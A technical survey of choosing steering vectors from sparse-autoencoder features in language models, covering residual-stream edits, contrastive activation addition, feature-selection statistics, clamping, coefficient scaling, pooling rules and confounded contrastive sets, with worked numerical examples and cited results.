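# Choosing Steering Directions from Sparse-Autoencoder Features: Statistical Selection and Its Effects on Behaviour

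## Residual streams, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders

Steering changes what a language model writes by editing its internal activations as it runs. Activations are the numbers the model computes between reading a text and choosing the next word. Steering leaves the model's weights and the user's prompt unchanged. Much recent work on steering relies on sparse autoencoders, small auxiliary networks that break an activation into parts that a person can often name.

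The best-known case dates from May 2024, when Anthropic put a steered version of its model Claude 3 Sonnet online for 24 hours. If a user wanted ideas for spending ten dollars, the model recommended driving across the Golden Gate Bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, the steering involved neither a hidden instruction nor fine-tuning. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the research behind the demonstration, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder on Claude's activations and found one component, or feature, that became active on mentions of the bridge. They report that when they held this feature at ten times its highest recorded value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

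A feature for a bridge is easy to identify, because a person can read the texts that activate it and see what they have in common. Features for a behaviour such as not flattering the user are harder to identify, because no list of telltale words marks the behaviour. A typical sparse autoencoder also has tens of thousands of features, so reading the texts for all of them is impractical. Statistical selection takes less work. It runs the model on texts that show the wanted behaviour and on texts that do not, records which features are active, and keeps those that distinguish the two sets.

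### The vector that every layer shares

A transformer, the network design behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a starting vector, its embedding. Each layer in turn applies a linear projection to the vector, computes an output from the result, and adds that output back to the vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it is the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

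This additive design makes steering possible. A vector that an experimenter adds after layer 13 reaches layer 14 in the same form as a vector that layer 13 wrote itself. The added vector also persists, because information stays in the stream unless a later layer actively removes it, as Elhage and colleagues point out.

Information moves between tokens too, but only forwards. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) illustrates this with the sentences "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal". The model has the same vector at "bar" in both sentences, because the words that settle its meaning come later. An edit at one token therefore affects only that token and the ones after it, and an activation recorded early in a text does not depend on what follows.

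In its simplest form the steering edit is one line:

h′ = h + λv

Here h is the residual stream at a chosen layer and token, v is the steering vector, and λ is the steering coefficient, which sets the strength of the steering. A negative λ steers in the opposite direction. Finding v is the difficult part.

### Steering vectors before sparse autoencoders

Early methods found v by optimisation, which had to be repeated for each new vector. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, showed that subtraction could replace this search. Their method, activation addition, takes two short prompts that differ in the property of interest, such as "Love" and "Hate". It runs the model on both, records the residual stream at one layer, and subtracts the second record from the first. It then multiplies the difference by a coefficient and adds it to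 the stream while the model processes an unrelated prompt. Given the opening "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with an insult, while the steered model continued with "you are so beautiful". With a wedding vector added at the most effective layer of GPT-2-XL (an OpenAI model with a 1,600-dimensional stream), more than 90% of completions contained wedding words, compared with about 2% without it.

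A single pair of prompts differs in many ways besides the intended one, and all of them end up in the vector. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, dealt with this by averaging over hundreds of pairs. (Later papers often cite the work under the first author's earlier surname, Rimsky.) Each pair consists of one multiple-choice question with two different answer letters attached, one matching the behaviour and the other its opposite. The steering vector is the mean difference:

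v = (1/|D|) Σ [ h(question, matching answer) − h(question, opposite answer) ]

The sum runs over the |D| questions in the dataset, and h is the residual stream at the answer letter. Summing tends to cancel what varies at random from pair to pair, leaving what all the pairs share. At run time, the method adds the vector at every token after the user's prompt.

Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat called a user's plan to eat only dessert at every meal a great idea with the sycophancy vector at a coefficient of 2, and advised against it at −2. Results on multiple-choice questions were less consistent. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a coefficient of 1 raised the average probability of the answer matching "corrigibility" (here, willingness to accept changes to itself) from 0.57 to 0.83. For sycophancy, the same coefficient slightly lowered the probability of the matching answer, from 0.63 to 0.60, when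 it was meant to raise it. Larger coefficients also worsened free-form text, so Panickssery and colleagues restricted the range.

A difference vector of this kind may combine flattery, agreement, cheerfulness and a preference for the letter A, with nothing in the vector to separate them. An experimenter can strengthen or weaken the whole vector but cannot remove one component. Sparse autoencoders provide a list of separate features that can be adjusted individually.

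### How a sparse autoencoder lists the parts

Sparse autoencoders are based on two hypotheses about how networks store concepts. The first is that many concepts correspond to directions in activation space. The second, the superposition hypothesis, is that a model can have more of these directions than dimensions because the directions are only almost perpendicular. If both are right, an activation vector is a sum of a few directions from a very large set, and it should be possible to learn that set from examples.

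A sparse autoencoder (SAE) makes the attempt in two steps. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, write them as

a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

The input x is the activation vector. The encoder turns x into a much longer vector a, whose entries are the feature activations, and the decoder uses a to build x̂, an approximation of x. W_enc and W_dec are learned matrices, and b_enc and b_dec are learned offsets. The function σ makes most entries of a zero and the rest positive. In the JumpReLU version, each feature has its own learned threshold. Values above the threshold stay unchanged, and lower values become zero.

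Training balances accuracy against economy. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + β‖a‖₀

where the first term is the squared reconstruction error, ‖a‖₀ counts the features that are not zero, and β sets the price of each additional one. The result is sparse indeed. In the Claude dictionaries of Templeton and colleagues, which held between about one million and 34 million features, fewer than 300 were active on an average token.

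Most steering experiments outside the large companies use smaller dictionaries. Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's open collection of dictionaries for its Gemma 2 models, provides 16,384 features for every layer of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models. It also has a dictionary of 131,072 features for every layer of the 9-billion-parameter model, and dictionaries of about a million for a few layers. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, lists 131,072 for layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

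The decoder equation also explains why a feature can serve as a steering vector. Written out, it is a weighted sum of the columns d₁, d₂, … of W_dec:

x̂ = b_dec + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + a_M d_M

M is the number of features. Each column has as many entries as the residual stream, so one can add it to the stream directly. Raising the activation of feature i by s moves the reconstruction by s·dᵢ, which is the additive edit with v = dᵢ and λ = s. Lieberum and colleagues keep every column at unit length during training, so in their dictionaries λ is the distance the stream moves.

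The encoder also has a vector for each feature, which could be added to the stream just as easily, but Jørgensen and Hansen explain why the decoder vector is the better choice. An encoder vector detects a feature, so it has to cancel out whatever might interfere with detection. Similarly, a filter that picks a voice out of a noisy room contains information about the noise, so playing the filter itself through a loudspeaker would not reproduce the voice. The decoder vector produces the signal, which is also what steering requires.

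None of this guarantees that the dictionary contains the right direction, or that steering with a feature does what its activating texts suggest. The Claude SAEs accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so their features may have missed up to 35%. Arad and colleagues describe two Gemma 2 features that are both easy to interpret, though only one is much use for steering. They tested both with the opening "She saw a". The first feature is active on the word "primary". A moderate push produced a sentence about a teacher, and a hard push produced the word "school" over and over, as though the previous word had been "primary". The second, a feature for "hair", produced a fluent sentence at a well-chosen strength, about a girl in a crowd with her hair a mess.

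### From recorded activations to changed behaviour

Methods that choose features by statistics follow the same general procedure but differ in detail. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) trace this procedure back to contrastive activation addition. Suppose we want a model to continue film reviews in a positive tone.

1. Collect activations. Run the model on positive and negative reviews, record the residual stream at one layer, and pass the records through the SAE's encoder. Each text now has a feature activation for every dictionary entry at every token, nearly all of them zero.
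2. Score the features. Compute a selection statistic for each one. A feature that averages 3.0 on positive reviews and 0.5 on negative ones has a difference in means of 2.5, and a feature that averages 1.0 on both scores nothing.
3. Narrow the list. Keep the k highest scorers, or apply further tests. Some survivors may be near-duplicates, since an SAE often divides one concept among several similar features (feature splitting).
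4. Build the vector. Combine the decoder directions of the surviving features into a single v, usually as a weighted sum.
5. Set the strength. Try several values of λ and look for one that changes the output without wrecking it.
6. Measure behaviour. Generate text on fresh prompts and score it, both for the tone and for anything else the edit may have disturbed.

The second and third stages measure only how features respond to existing text. The procedure doesn't examine what the model writes under steering until the fifth stage, after it has discarded almost the whole dictionary. A feature can separate positive from negative reviews perfectly and still have little influence on the next word, as the example of "primary" shows. How well selection works depends largely on how common such features are.

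Training a vector by gradient descent avoids the gap because it optimises the vector for its effect on the model's output from the first step. The experimenter adds an arbitrary vector v to the residual stream and uses a loss to measure how far the output is from the target text. They then backpropagate the loss through the frozen model, adjust v slightly to reduce it, and repeat. This method needs a loss that captures the behaviour and a new round of optimisation for every new goal. Like a difference vector, the result is a single vector with no labelled components.

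Statistical selection needs only forward passes, averages and a ranking. Training the SAE beforehand does require gradients and a lot of compute. Gemma Scope took more than a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3. But the SAE's loss concerns only reconstruction, so the same dictionary can be used for tasks as different as flattery and film reviews.

### Scoring a steered model

It is easy to steer a model into mentioning bridges if the rest of the text is allowed to get worse, so a useful score has to penalise that damage. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that compares steering methods on one scale. Later papers on SAE steering have adopted its scoring rule, but they disagree about its first result, in which SAEs did worse than simple baselines.

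The steered model answers ordinary instructions, such as a request for a poem, while the edit pushes it towards a concept such as baseball. A second language model then grades each answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether the concept appears naturally, whether the answer follows the instruction, and whether it is fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

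| Answer | Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Ordinary mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good poem with baseball worked in | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Good poem, baseball forced in | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.50 |
| Fluent, half on task, baseball forced in | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.33 | 1.20 |
| Good poem, no baseball | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 |
| "Baseball" repeated without end | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |

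The ordinary mean gives the third and fourth answers the same score, although steering had no visible effect on the fourth. The harmonic mean gives them different scores. Its formula is undefined when a grade is zero, so the score takes the limit as that grade approaches zero. With a concept grade of 0.01 and full marks elsewhere, the score is 3/101, or about 0.03, and it approaches zero as the concept grade does. Steering therefore scores zero both when it is too weak to notice and when it makes the model's output incoherent.

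The harmonic mean of three grades of 0, 1 or 2 can take only five values: 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 and 2. AxBench scores each answer this way and then averages the scores over many answers, so different sets of answers can produce the same result. An average of 0.5 could mean that a quarter of the answers scored 2 and the rest 0, or that half scored 1 and the rest 0. The order of the two steps also affects the result. If one answer has grades 0, 2, 2 and another has 2, 2, 0, both score 0, so the method scores 0. Averaging the grades first would give 1, 2, 1, whose harmonic mean is 1.2, even though neither answer was usable.

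AxBench measures whether a concept appears in text that remains readable and on task. Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4 rate, from 1 to 10, how strongly free-form answers displayed a behaviour. Liu and colleagues report a success rate for shifting sentiment or removing toxicity, and they report fluency separately. They don't combine the two into one score, so a method can improve on one measure while getting worse on the other.

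## Turning selected features into a change to the residual stream

After selecting features, the experimenter can add the features' decoder directions to the residual stream, or they can pass the stream through the SAE, change the chosen feature activations and decode the result. The two methods sometimes produce exactly the same edit. When they differ, it is usually because the SAE fails to reconstruct part of the activation.

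### Adding decoder directions

When only one feature is selected, the steering vector is that feature's decoder direction dᵢ, and the edit is h′ = h + λdᵢ. This edit needs only one column of the decoder matrix, so the SAE does not have to run while the model generates text. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, used this edit with λ = 1 for 300 features in each of four models.

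With several features, the experimenter also has to choose weights. The usual rule, in the form Liu and colleagues give it, is

v = Σ āᵢ⁺dᵢ − Σ āⱼ⁻dⱼ

The first sum covers the selected features that are more active on texts showing the wanted behaviour, and āᵢ⁺ is feature i's mean activation on those texts. The second sum covers the selected features that are more active on the contrasting texts, and āⱼ⁻ is feature j's mean activation on those. Each feature's weight in the vector therefore roughly matches its strength in real examples.

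*Strengthening Target-Language Features* (2026), a method for steering multilingual models towards a chosen language, instead weights each feature by its mean activation on sentences in the target language minus its mean on matching sentences in a reference language. The choice between the mean and the difference matters most for features that are active on both sets. If a feature averages 3.0 on the target-language sentences and 2.5 on the reference sentences, weighting by the mean gives it 3.0 and weighting by the difference gives it 0.5.

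Difference weights also show how these vectors relate to contrastive activation addition, which *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) treats as the parent of the whole approach. Every activation is the sum of its SAE reconstruction and an error e. Averaging over the two sets of texts and subtracting gives

v_CAA = Σ (āᵢ⁺ − āᵢ⁻)dᵢ + (ē⁺ − ē⁻)

where the sum runs over the whole dictionary and ē is the mean error on each set. The decoder's offset cancels. Selecting features with difference weights amounts to deleting most terms of this sum, along with the error term. If the deleted terms are noise, the vector improves. If some of them carry the behaviour, it gets weaker.

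### What happens when directions overlap

A residual stream with only three dimensions is enough to show the arithmetic. Take two selected features:

h = (3, 4, 0), d₁ = (1, 0, 0), d₂ = (0.6, 0, 0.8)

Both directions have length 1, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6. With mean activations of 2 and 1, the steering vector is

v = 2d₁ + 1d₂ = (2.6, 0, 0.8)

At λ = 1 the stream becomes (5.6, 4, 0.8), and its norm (length) rises from 5 to √48, or about 6.93. The vector v is 2.72 long, whereas two perpendicular directions with the same weights would have given a vector 2.24 long.

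The overlap also means that adding one feature moves the stream along the other feature's direction. Adding 2d₁ alone moves the stream by 2 along d₁ and by 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 along d₂. With both features in the vector, the movement along d₂ is 2.2, more than twice the weight of 1 that the experimenter chose. An SAE's encoder can partly correct for overlap when it computes feature activations, but if a later layer simply projects the stream onto d₂, that projection changes by the full 2.2.

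Subtracting a feature's direction can even push the stream towards that feature. If feature 2 belonged to the contrasting texts, the vector would be 2d₁ − d₂ = (1.4, 0, −0.8). Its component along d₂ is 1.4 × 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.2, so adding the vector would push the stream slightly towards feature 2 instead of away from it.

Real dictionaries contain overlaps of this size. Among the top five features for detoxifying Gemma 2 2B, Liu and colleagues list neighbours with cosines from about 0.18 to 0.54. Duan uses this crowding to predict which features will have side effects, whereas Liu and colleagues deliberately add neighbours to recover concepts that the SAE has split. They multiply each neighbour's mean activation by its highest cosine with any core feature, so a neighbour with a mean of 2 and a cosine of 0.3 gets a weight of 0.6. This scaling did better than unscaled weights in ten of twelve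 comparisons, but by at most 2.3 percentage points, and most of the gains were smaller than the variation between runs.

Equal weights are another option. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) add three unit-length directions and multiply the sum by one coefficient. In Alibaba's Qwen3 1.7B, the cosines between the three directions are −0.02, 0.24 and 0.11. The squared length of the sum is 3 plus twice the total of the cosines, or 3.66, so the sum has length 1.91. A coefficient of −500 on all three moves the residual stream by about 955, nearly as far as −1000 on one feature. If an experimenter compares one feature with three at the same coefficient, the three-feature edit is nearly twice as large, so the comparison varies the size of the edit as well as the number of features.

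### Changing activations inside the SAE

Clamping, the technique behind Golden Gate Claude, fixes a feature's activation at a chosen value. Jørgensen and Hansen set it out in these steps:

1. Encode h into feature activations, and decode them into a reconstruction ĥ.
2. Record the reconstruction error, e = h − ĥ.
3. Replace the activation aᵢ of the chosen feature with a value α, leaving the others alone.
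4. Decode the edited activations, and add e back.

Only one activation has changed, so the decoder's output moves by (α − aᵢ)dᵢ. Adding e back restores everything else, which leaves

h′ = h + (α − aᵢ)dᵢ

Clamping with the error term therefore also adds a multiple of the decoder direction, but the multiple varies from token to token. With α = 5, the edit adds 5dᵢ where the feature is inactive and 2dᵢ where its activation is already 3. Where the activation is 7, the edit subtracts 2dᵢ, weakening a feature it was meant to strengthen. Duan added a fixed amount to avoid these changes of sign. However, clamping avoids adding the full amount to a feature that is already strong.

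An experimenter can also clamp several features at once. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) clamps a group of features associated with hazards, setting each to its own mean activation on correctly identified hazard cases, or to twice that mean. The mean is a normal level for the behaviour, whereas the Golden Gate experiment's setting of ten times the highest recorded value is far outside the range on which the SAE trained.

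Arad and colleagues raise a feature's activation instead of fixing it. They add s·a_max, where s is a steering factor and a_max is the highest activation recorded on the opening of the prompt. The model then continues from the decoder's output. Their formula has no error term, so the edit comes to

h′ = h − e + s·a_max·dᵢ

The steering factor controls the last term but has no influence on −e, which is present even when s is zero.

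The three-dimensional example shows how leaving out the reconstruction error can change the result. Suppose the dictionary contains only d₁ and d₂, with no offset. Neither has a component along the second axis, so no combination of them can reproduce the 4 in h = (3, 4, 0). The best reconstruction is 3d₁ = (3, 0, 0), and the error is (0, 4, 0). Raising feature 1 by 2 and passing on the decoder's output gives (5, 0, 0). Adding the error back gives (5, 4, 0), the same result as adding 2d₁ directly to h. Even if feature 1 were left unchanged, replacing h with its reconstruction would reduce the vector's length from 5 to 3.

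Reconstruction errors in working dictionaries are substantial. The Claude SAEs in *Scaling Monosemanticity* may have missed as much as 35% of the variance. If they did, the typical length of the reconstruction error e is √0.35, or about 59%, of the typical distance between an activation and the average activation, which is comparable to a strong steering vector. If an experimenter drops e and compares the steered model with an unmodified one, the result mixes the effect of the feature with the effect of dropping e.

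Some of the error comes from concepts that the dictionary lacks, and some comes from the training penalty. Many SAEs are trained with a penalty proportional to the size of each activation. For a single feature with true strength t, activation a and a decoder direction of length 1, training then minimises (t − a)² + ca, where c sets the strength of the penalty. The minimum is at a = t − c/2, so the activation is smaller than the feature's true strength. *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* describes an attempt to correct this by modifying and fine-tuning a trained SAE, which reduced squared error by 9%. Substituting reconstructions into the model raises its perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text), and the correction reduced that rise by 24%. A penalty that only counts active features, like the one in Gemma Scope, does not shrink activations in this way, but it cannot supply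 missing directions.

One way to avoid the problem is to keep the reconstruction error e, as Jørgensen and Hansen do. The other is to skip decoding. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, use the SAE only to find features and then add the decoder vectors directly, so reconstruction error cannot enter the stream. Keeping e has one drawback when the aim is to remove a concept, because any part of the concept that the SAE failed to capture is in e and goes back into the stream unchanged.

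### Edits that do nothing when the feature is silent

Adding a constant vector changes every token it is applied to, whatever the text is about. Other edits depend on the feature's current activation, and some have no effect on tokens where it is zero. When the error term is kept, the common forms compare as follows.

| Edit | Change to h at activation aᵢ | Change when the feature is silent |
|---|---|---|
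| Add λdᵢ | λdᵢ | λdᵢ |
| Clamp to α | (α − aᵢ)dᵢ | αdᵢ |
| Multiply the activation by m | (m − 1)aᵢdᵢ | none |
| Clamp to zero | −aᵢdᵢ | none |

Clamping a feature to a positive value changes the residual stream most where the feature is silent. Clamping to zero changes it only where the feature is active, so the method looks mild in tests on text where the feature is silent. If a feature for insults is silent on a page of arithmetic, clamping it to zero changes nothing, while subtracting a fixed multiple of its decoder direction changes the residual stream at every token. A fair comparison of clamping to zero and subtraction has to include text on which the feature is active.

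Conditional edits depend on the encoder detecting the feature. If an insult feature does not activate on a sarcastic insult, clamping it to zero does nothing there. Conditional edits are also poorly suited to creating behaviour, because multiplying an activation of zero by any number leaves it at zero. To make a model mention a bridge in a reply about spending ten dollars, the experimenter has to add a vector to the residual stream where the bridge feature is inactive.

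Conditional Activation Steering, as *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) summarises it, separates the condition for steering from the steering itself. It adds a behaviour vector only when the activation is similar enough to a second vector, which represents the circumstances that should trigger the behaviour. The method can create behaviour that is absent, because the trigger need not be the behaviour itself. *Don't Lose Focus* also describes an adaptive form of Angular Steering, which rotates the activation instead of adding to it, but only if the activation already points partly in the target direction. Both methods require an additional detector, which can be wrong.

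### Choosing the layer and the tokens

Each SAE is trained on activations from one layer, so that layer is the natural place for the edit. Clamping has to happen there, because the encoder needs activations like those it was trained on. A decoder direction can also be added at other layers, since all layers share the residual stream. Ye and colleagues added feature vectors from one layer at several depths. They report the best result across all the layers and strengths they tried, and caution that this may overstate what a single setting chosen in advance would achieve.

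Most experimenters pick a layer somewhere from the middle of the model onwards. Liu and colleagues used layer 14 in both Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, and Llama 2 7B, which has 32. Jørgensen and Hansen developed their method on layer 32 of the 42 in Gemma 2 9B because they expected steering to work reasonably well in the second half of the model. They then tested it on layer 17, which they had not used for any tuning. An earlier edit passes through more layers that can build on it or transform it, so it acts less directly on the next word. Arad and colleagues found that features with a strong direct effect on output are mostly in later layers.

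The choice of tokens to steer matters because the model generates its answer one token at a time after processing the prompt, and each new token's residual stream starts from its own embedding. A vector added at one token therefore affects later tokens only through attention, which copies information from earlier positions. To apply the vector at full strength throughout an answer, the experimenter has to add it again at every generated token.

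Papers differ widely in which tokens they steer. *Strengthening Target-Language Features* applies its vector once, at the last token of the prompt, just before the model predicts the first token of its response. This suits a property such as language, which the first words of an answer largely determine. Ye and colleagues steer only during generation, so the model processes the question unsteered. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steer both the prompt and the answer, including the formatting tokens that mark whose turn it is. Jørgensen and Hansen also edit the marker that opens every sequence. Steering the prompt can change how the model represents the question as well as how it answers, which makes it harder to tell whether a poor answer comes from bad writing or a misread instruction.

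The steering strength can also change during an answer. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference in Language* (2025) reports that a constant coefficient can make a model repeat a word such as "Since" over and over. It instead uses a coefficient that decays during generation. Steering is strongest at the start, where it can trigger step-by-step reasoning, and then weakens so that the model can finish without it.

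### Setting the coefficient

Experimenters usually choose λ relative to some natural scale. The Golden Gate experiment used the feature's own maximum activation. This relates the size of the edit to how strongly the feature occurs in ordinary text, but a feature with a low maximum gets a small edit even where the residual stream has a large norm. Arad and colleagues scale by the strongest activation on the current prompt, so the same steering factor can produce edits of different sizes on different prompts.

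The other common scale is the norm of the residual stream. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen averaged the norm over all prompt tokens at the layer they steered and used that average to set the range of coefficients.

| Model | Mean norm on prompts | Largest coefficient in the range | Coefficient ÷ norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1577 | 1000 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 772 | 400 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35 | 10 | 0.29 |

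A coefficient of 10 is the top of the range for Llama but would be under 1% of the residual stream's norm in Qwen. A single average norm can mislead even within one model, because the norm differs between the prompt and the generated tokens. In Qwen, a coefficient of 1000 equals 63% of the norm on the prompt but 119% on generated tokens, where the norm is about 840.

Coefficients cannot be compared across SAEs, partly because the models differ and partly because the SAEs may scale their decoder directions differently. Doubling a decoder direction and halving its feature activations leaves every reconstruction unchanged, so the direction's length is a convention. A coefficient of 10 moves the activation by 10 if the direction has length 1, but by only 5 if it has length 0.5. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) rescales its decoder directions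 to length 1, as Gemma Scope does. *Scaling Monosemanticity* lets the lengths vary during training, then divides each direction by its length and multiplies the feature activation by that length.

The activations used to train an SAE may also be on a different scale from the model's own. Before training, *Scaling Monosemanticity* multiplied all activations by a constant so that their average squared norm equalled the number of dimensions. In a stream of 4,096 dimensions, that makes a typical norm 64. If the original norm was 640, a push of 1 in the SAE's units is a push of 10 in the model's. The dictionaries in *Steered Generation* represent the query vectors inside individual attention heads, so their coefficients do not measure distance in the residual stream.

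Edits made with different dictionaries or different numbers of features are easier to compare if we divide the length of the whole edit by the norm of the stream at the tokens it changes, ‖λv‖/‖h‖. In the three-dimensional example, this ratio is 2.72/5, or 0.54. The ratio leaves out direction, which also affects the norm of the edited stream. In the example, v points partly along h, so the edit raises the norm from 5 to 6.93, while a perpendicular edit of the same length would raise it only to 5.69.

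No single strength is likely to suit every feature, even within one dictionary. Jørgensen and Hansen tried 20 clamping values for each feature, from 100 to 575. They used some of the answers to choose the best value and reported the score on the rest. By their account, AxBench had used one steering strength for all its features.

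## Which activations the selection is based on

The experimenter has to choose which texts to run through the model and at which tokens to record feature activations, because a selection statistic can rank features only from the recorded data. If the texts lack the behaviour, or the activations are recorded at the wrong tokens, the features that control the behaviour may have activations of zero in the data, and no statistic will then rank them highly.

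### From many tokens to one number

An SAE gives each feature one activation per token, but most statistics use one number per text. A pooling rule reduces the activations to that one number. Suppose a feature has activations (0, 0, 6, 0) over four tokens. Its mean is 1.5, its maximum is 6, and its value at the last token is 0. A second, steadier feature with activations (2, 2, 2, 2) gets 2 under all three rules. Mean pooling ranks the second feature higher, maximum pooling ranks the first higher, and reading only the last token misses the first.

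Text length also matters. Adding four tokens on which the brief feature is inactive halves its mean to 0.75 but leaves its maximum at 6. But with maximum pooling, a longer text gives a stray activation more chances to occur. A feature that fires at random on 1% of tokens is active somewhere in 18% of 20-token texts and in 87% of 200-token texts. If the texts showing the wanted behaviour happen to be longer, this feature will look relevant even though it fires at random.

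The last token can carry information about the whole text, since attention copies information forwards, but how well it does so depends on the property. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) compares pooling rules for detecting environmental, social and governance content, and reports the best results from the last token on the environmental task and from the maximum over tokens on the other two. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) found that averaging over tokens beat the last token for steering a model towards a language. Language is present throughout a text, whereas the final token is often only punctuation.

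Steering vectors from neighbouring tokens can differ greatly in how often they work. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) built steering vectors for 512 concepts from each of the four formatting tokens that end a Llama 3.1 8B prompt. For fears, such as a fear of marriage, 74.5% of the vectors from one token worked, compared with 9.3% from the next token. The best token for fears was the worst of the four for moods, where 72.5% of its vectors worked, compared with 99% for another token. These were ordinary activation vectors rather than SAE features, but an SAE takes the same residual stream as input.

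*CorrSteer* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2025) provides the clearest comparison of pooling rules for SAE features. It selects features whose activations correlate with success on a task. Without steering, Gemma 2 2B refused 44.6% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a safety benchmark. Steering with features chosen by maximum pooling raised this to 67.5%, and mean pooling lowered it to zero. This gap is far larger than the variation in maximum-pooling results between random splits of the data, which had a standard deviation of about nine points. Cho and colleagues say mean pooling did worse because averaging dilutes sparse signals. But dilution alone should produce a weak edit and a score near 44.6%, so mean pooling probably selected different features as well. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the two rules gave identical scores because each answer is a single token.

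### Contrastive sets that differ in more than one way

A statistic that compares two sets of texts responds to any difference between them. Suppose 80% of the positive film reviews in the earlier example concern sports films, and only 20% of the negative ones do. A feature that activates at 5 on sports reviews and 0 on others averages 4 on the positive set and 1 on the negative set. Its difference of 3 is larger than the 2.5 for the feature that tracks positive tone. Collecting more reviews in the same proportions would not remove this difference, because averaging removes only random differences.

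Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, deliberately introduced a topic confound. They built mean-difference vectors for ten AxBench concepts, once from texts with a natural mix of topics and once from a set of the same size in which about 90% of the texts came from one topic cluster. The skewed set lowered the steering score from 0.565 to 0.306, and the resulting vector had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic direction. Removing the topic component raised the score to 0.583.

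An SAE would list topic features separately, so an experimenter could remove them by hand. This is harder when the confound is wording that usually accompanies the behaviour. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, compared texts containing step-by-step reasoning with ordinary web text. They cut all texts to 64 tokens, used maximum pooling and kept the 100 features that best separated the two sets. Then, for each feature, they inserted a few of the tokens that most strongly activate it into web text without reasoning. Depending on the model, layer and dataset, between 45% and 90% of the features became more active, counting even small increases.

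Many of the remaining features responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or to the formal wording of a textbook problem. For 248 of them, Ma and colleagues had a language model write counterexamples: non-reasoning text that activated the feature and paraphrased reasoning that did not. None of the 248 met their definition of a genuine reasoning feature. This definition is strict because it requires a single feature to respond to reasoning however it is worded, and it does not address whether many features together represent reasoning. Still, the result is poor for a selection procedure that had separated the two sets of texts well.

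Sparsity may make SAEs especially prone to this. Suppose reasoning text adds a fixed cue with strength 5 along one direction, and varied content with strength 0.5 along each of 100 other directions. All the directions are perpendicular, so the cue and the varied content have the same total length. The training penalty in the previous section reduces each activation by c/2. With c = 1, the cue keeps an activation of 4.5, while the other 100 activations fall to zero. Ma and colleagues prove a general version of this result for an idealised SAE with a perfect dictionary.

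Matching the two sets more closely removes some of these problems before scoring. *AutoLexSteer* (Wang, Cowley and colleagues, 2026) steers models from one word towards a related one, using pairs of clue lists that share some words and differ in others. It discards pairs whose lists differ in length by more than two tokens, pairs that give away the answer, and pairs that nearly repeat another. Only about a quarter of the pairs pass all the filters. Another option is to find the length-sensitive features and exclude them. *Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) identifies such features by comparing the longest and shortest tenths of human-written texts within each subject area and selecting the features with the largest differences in every area.

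### Reading before or after the behaviour

Even with well-matched texts, researchers must choose which activations to read from them. Ye and colleagues tested this choice on three instruction-tuned models, changing only the source of the activations. The four task families were mentioning everyday things such as cats or coffee (11 targets), adopting a persona or style (7 targets), refusing requests, and giving readable but nonsensical answers. They built each vector from 16 source prompts and tested it on unrelated questions, such as "What supports creativity?" An answer counted as a success only if a judge model rated it as both readable and showing the target behaviour.

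The source texts came in three forms. For an emoji-heavy style, the prompt-only text contained an instruction to use emoji and a question. The prompt-and-answer text added a reply full of emoji, and the answer-only text contained just the reply. Each score below is an average over the four families, using the best layers and strength for each source.

| Source text | Tokens read | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Average |
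|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | Last | 0.336 | 0.506 | 0.586 | 0.476 |
| Prompt only | Mean | 0.164 | 0.400 | 0.435 | 0.333 |
| Prompt and answer | Last | 0.060 | 0.210 | 0.473 | 0.248 |
| Prompt and answer | Mean | 0.231 | 0.527 | 0.521 | 0.426 |
| Answer only | Last | 0.078 | 0.241 | 0.330 | 0.216 |
| Answer only | Mean | 0.119 | 0.193 | 0.281 | 0.198 |

The answer-only texts did worst, although they all displayed the behaviour. Adding an answer to the prompt and taking activations from the new last token cut average success from 0.476 to 0.248. On Qwen, however, averaging over the prompt and answer did slightly better than using the last token of the prompt.

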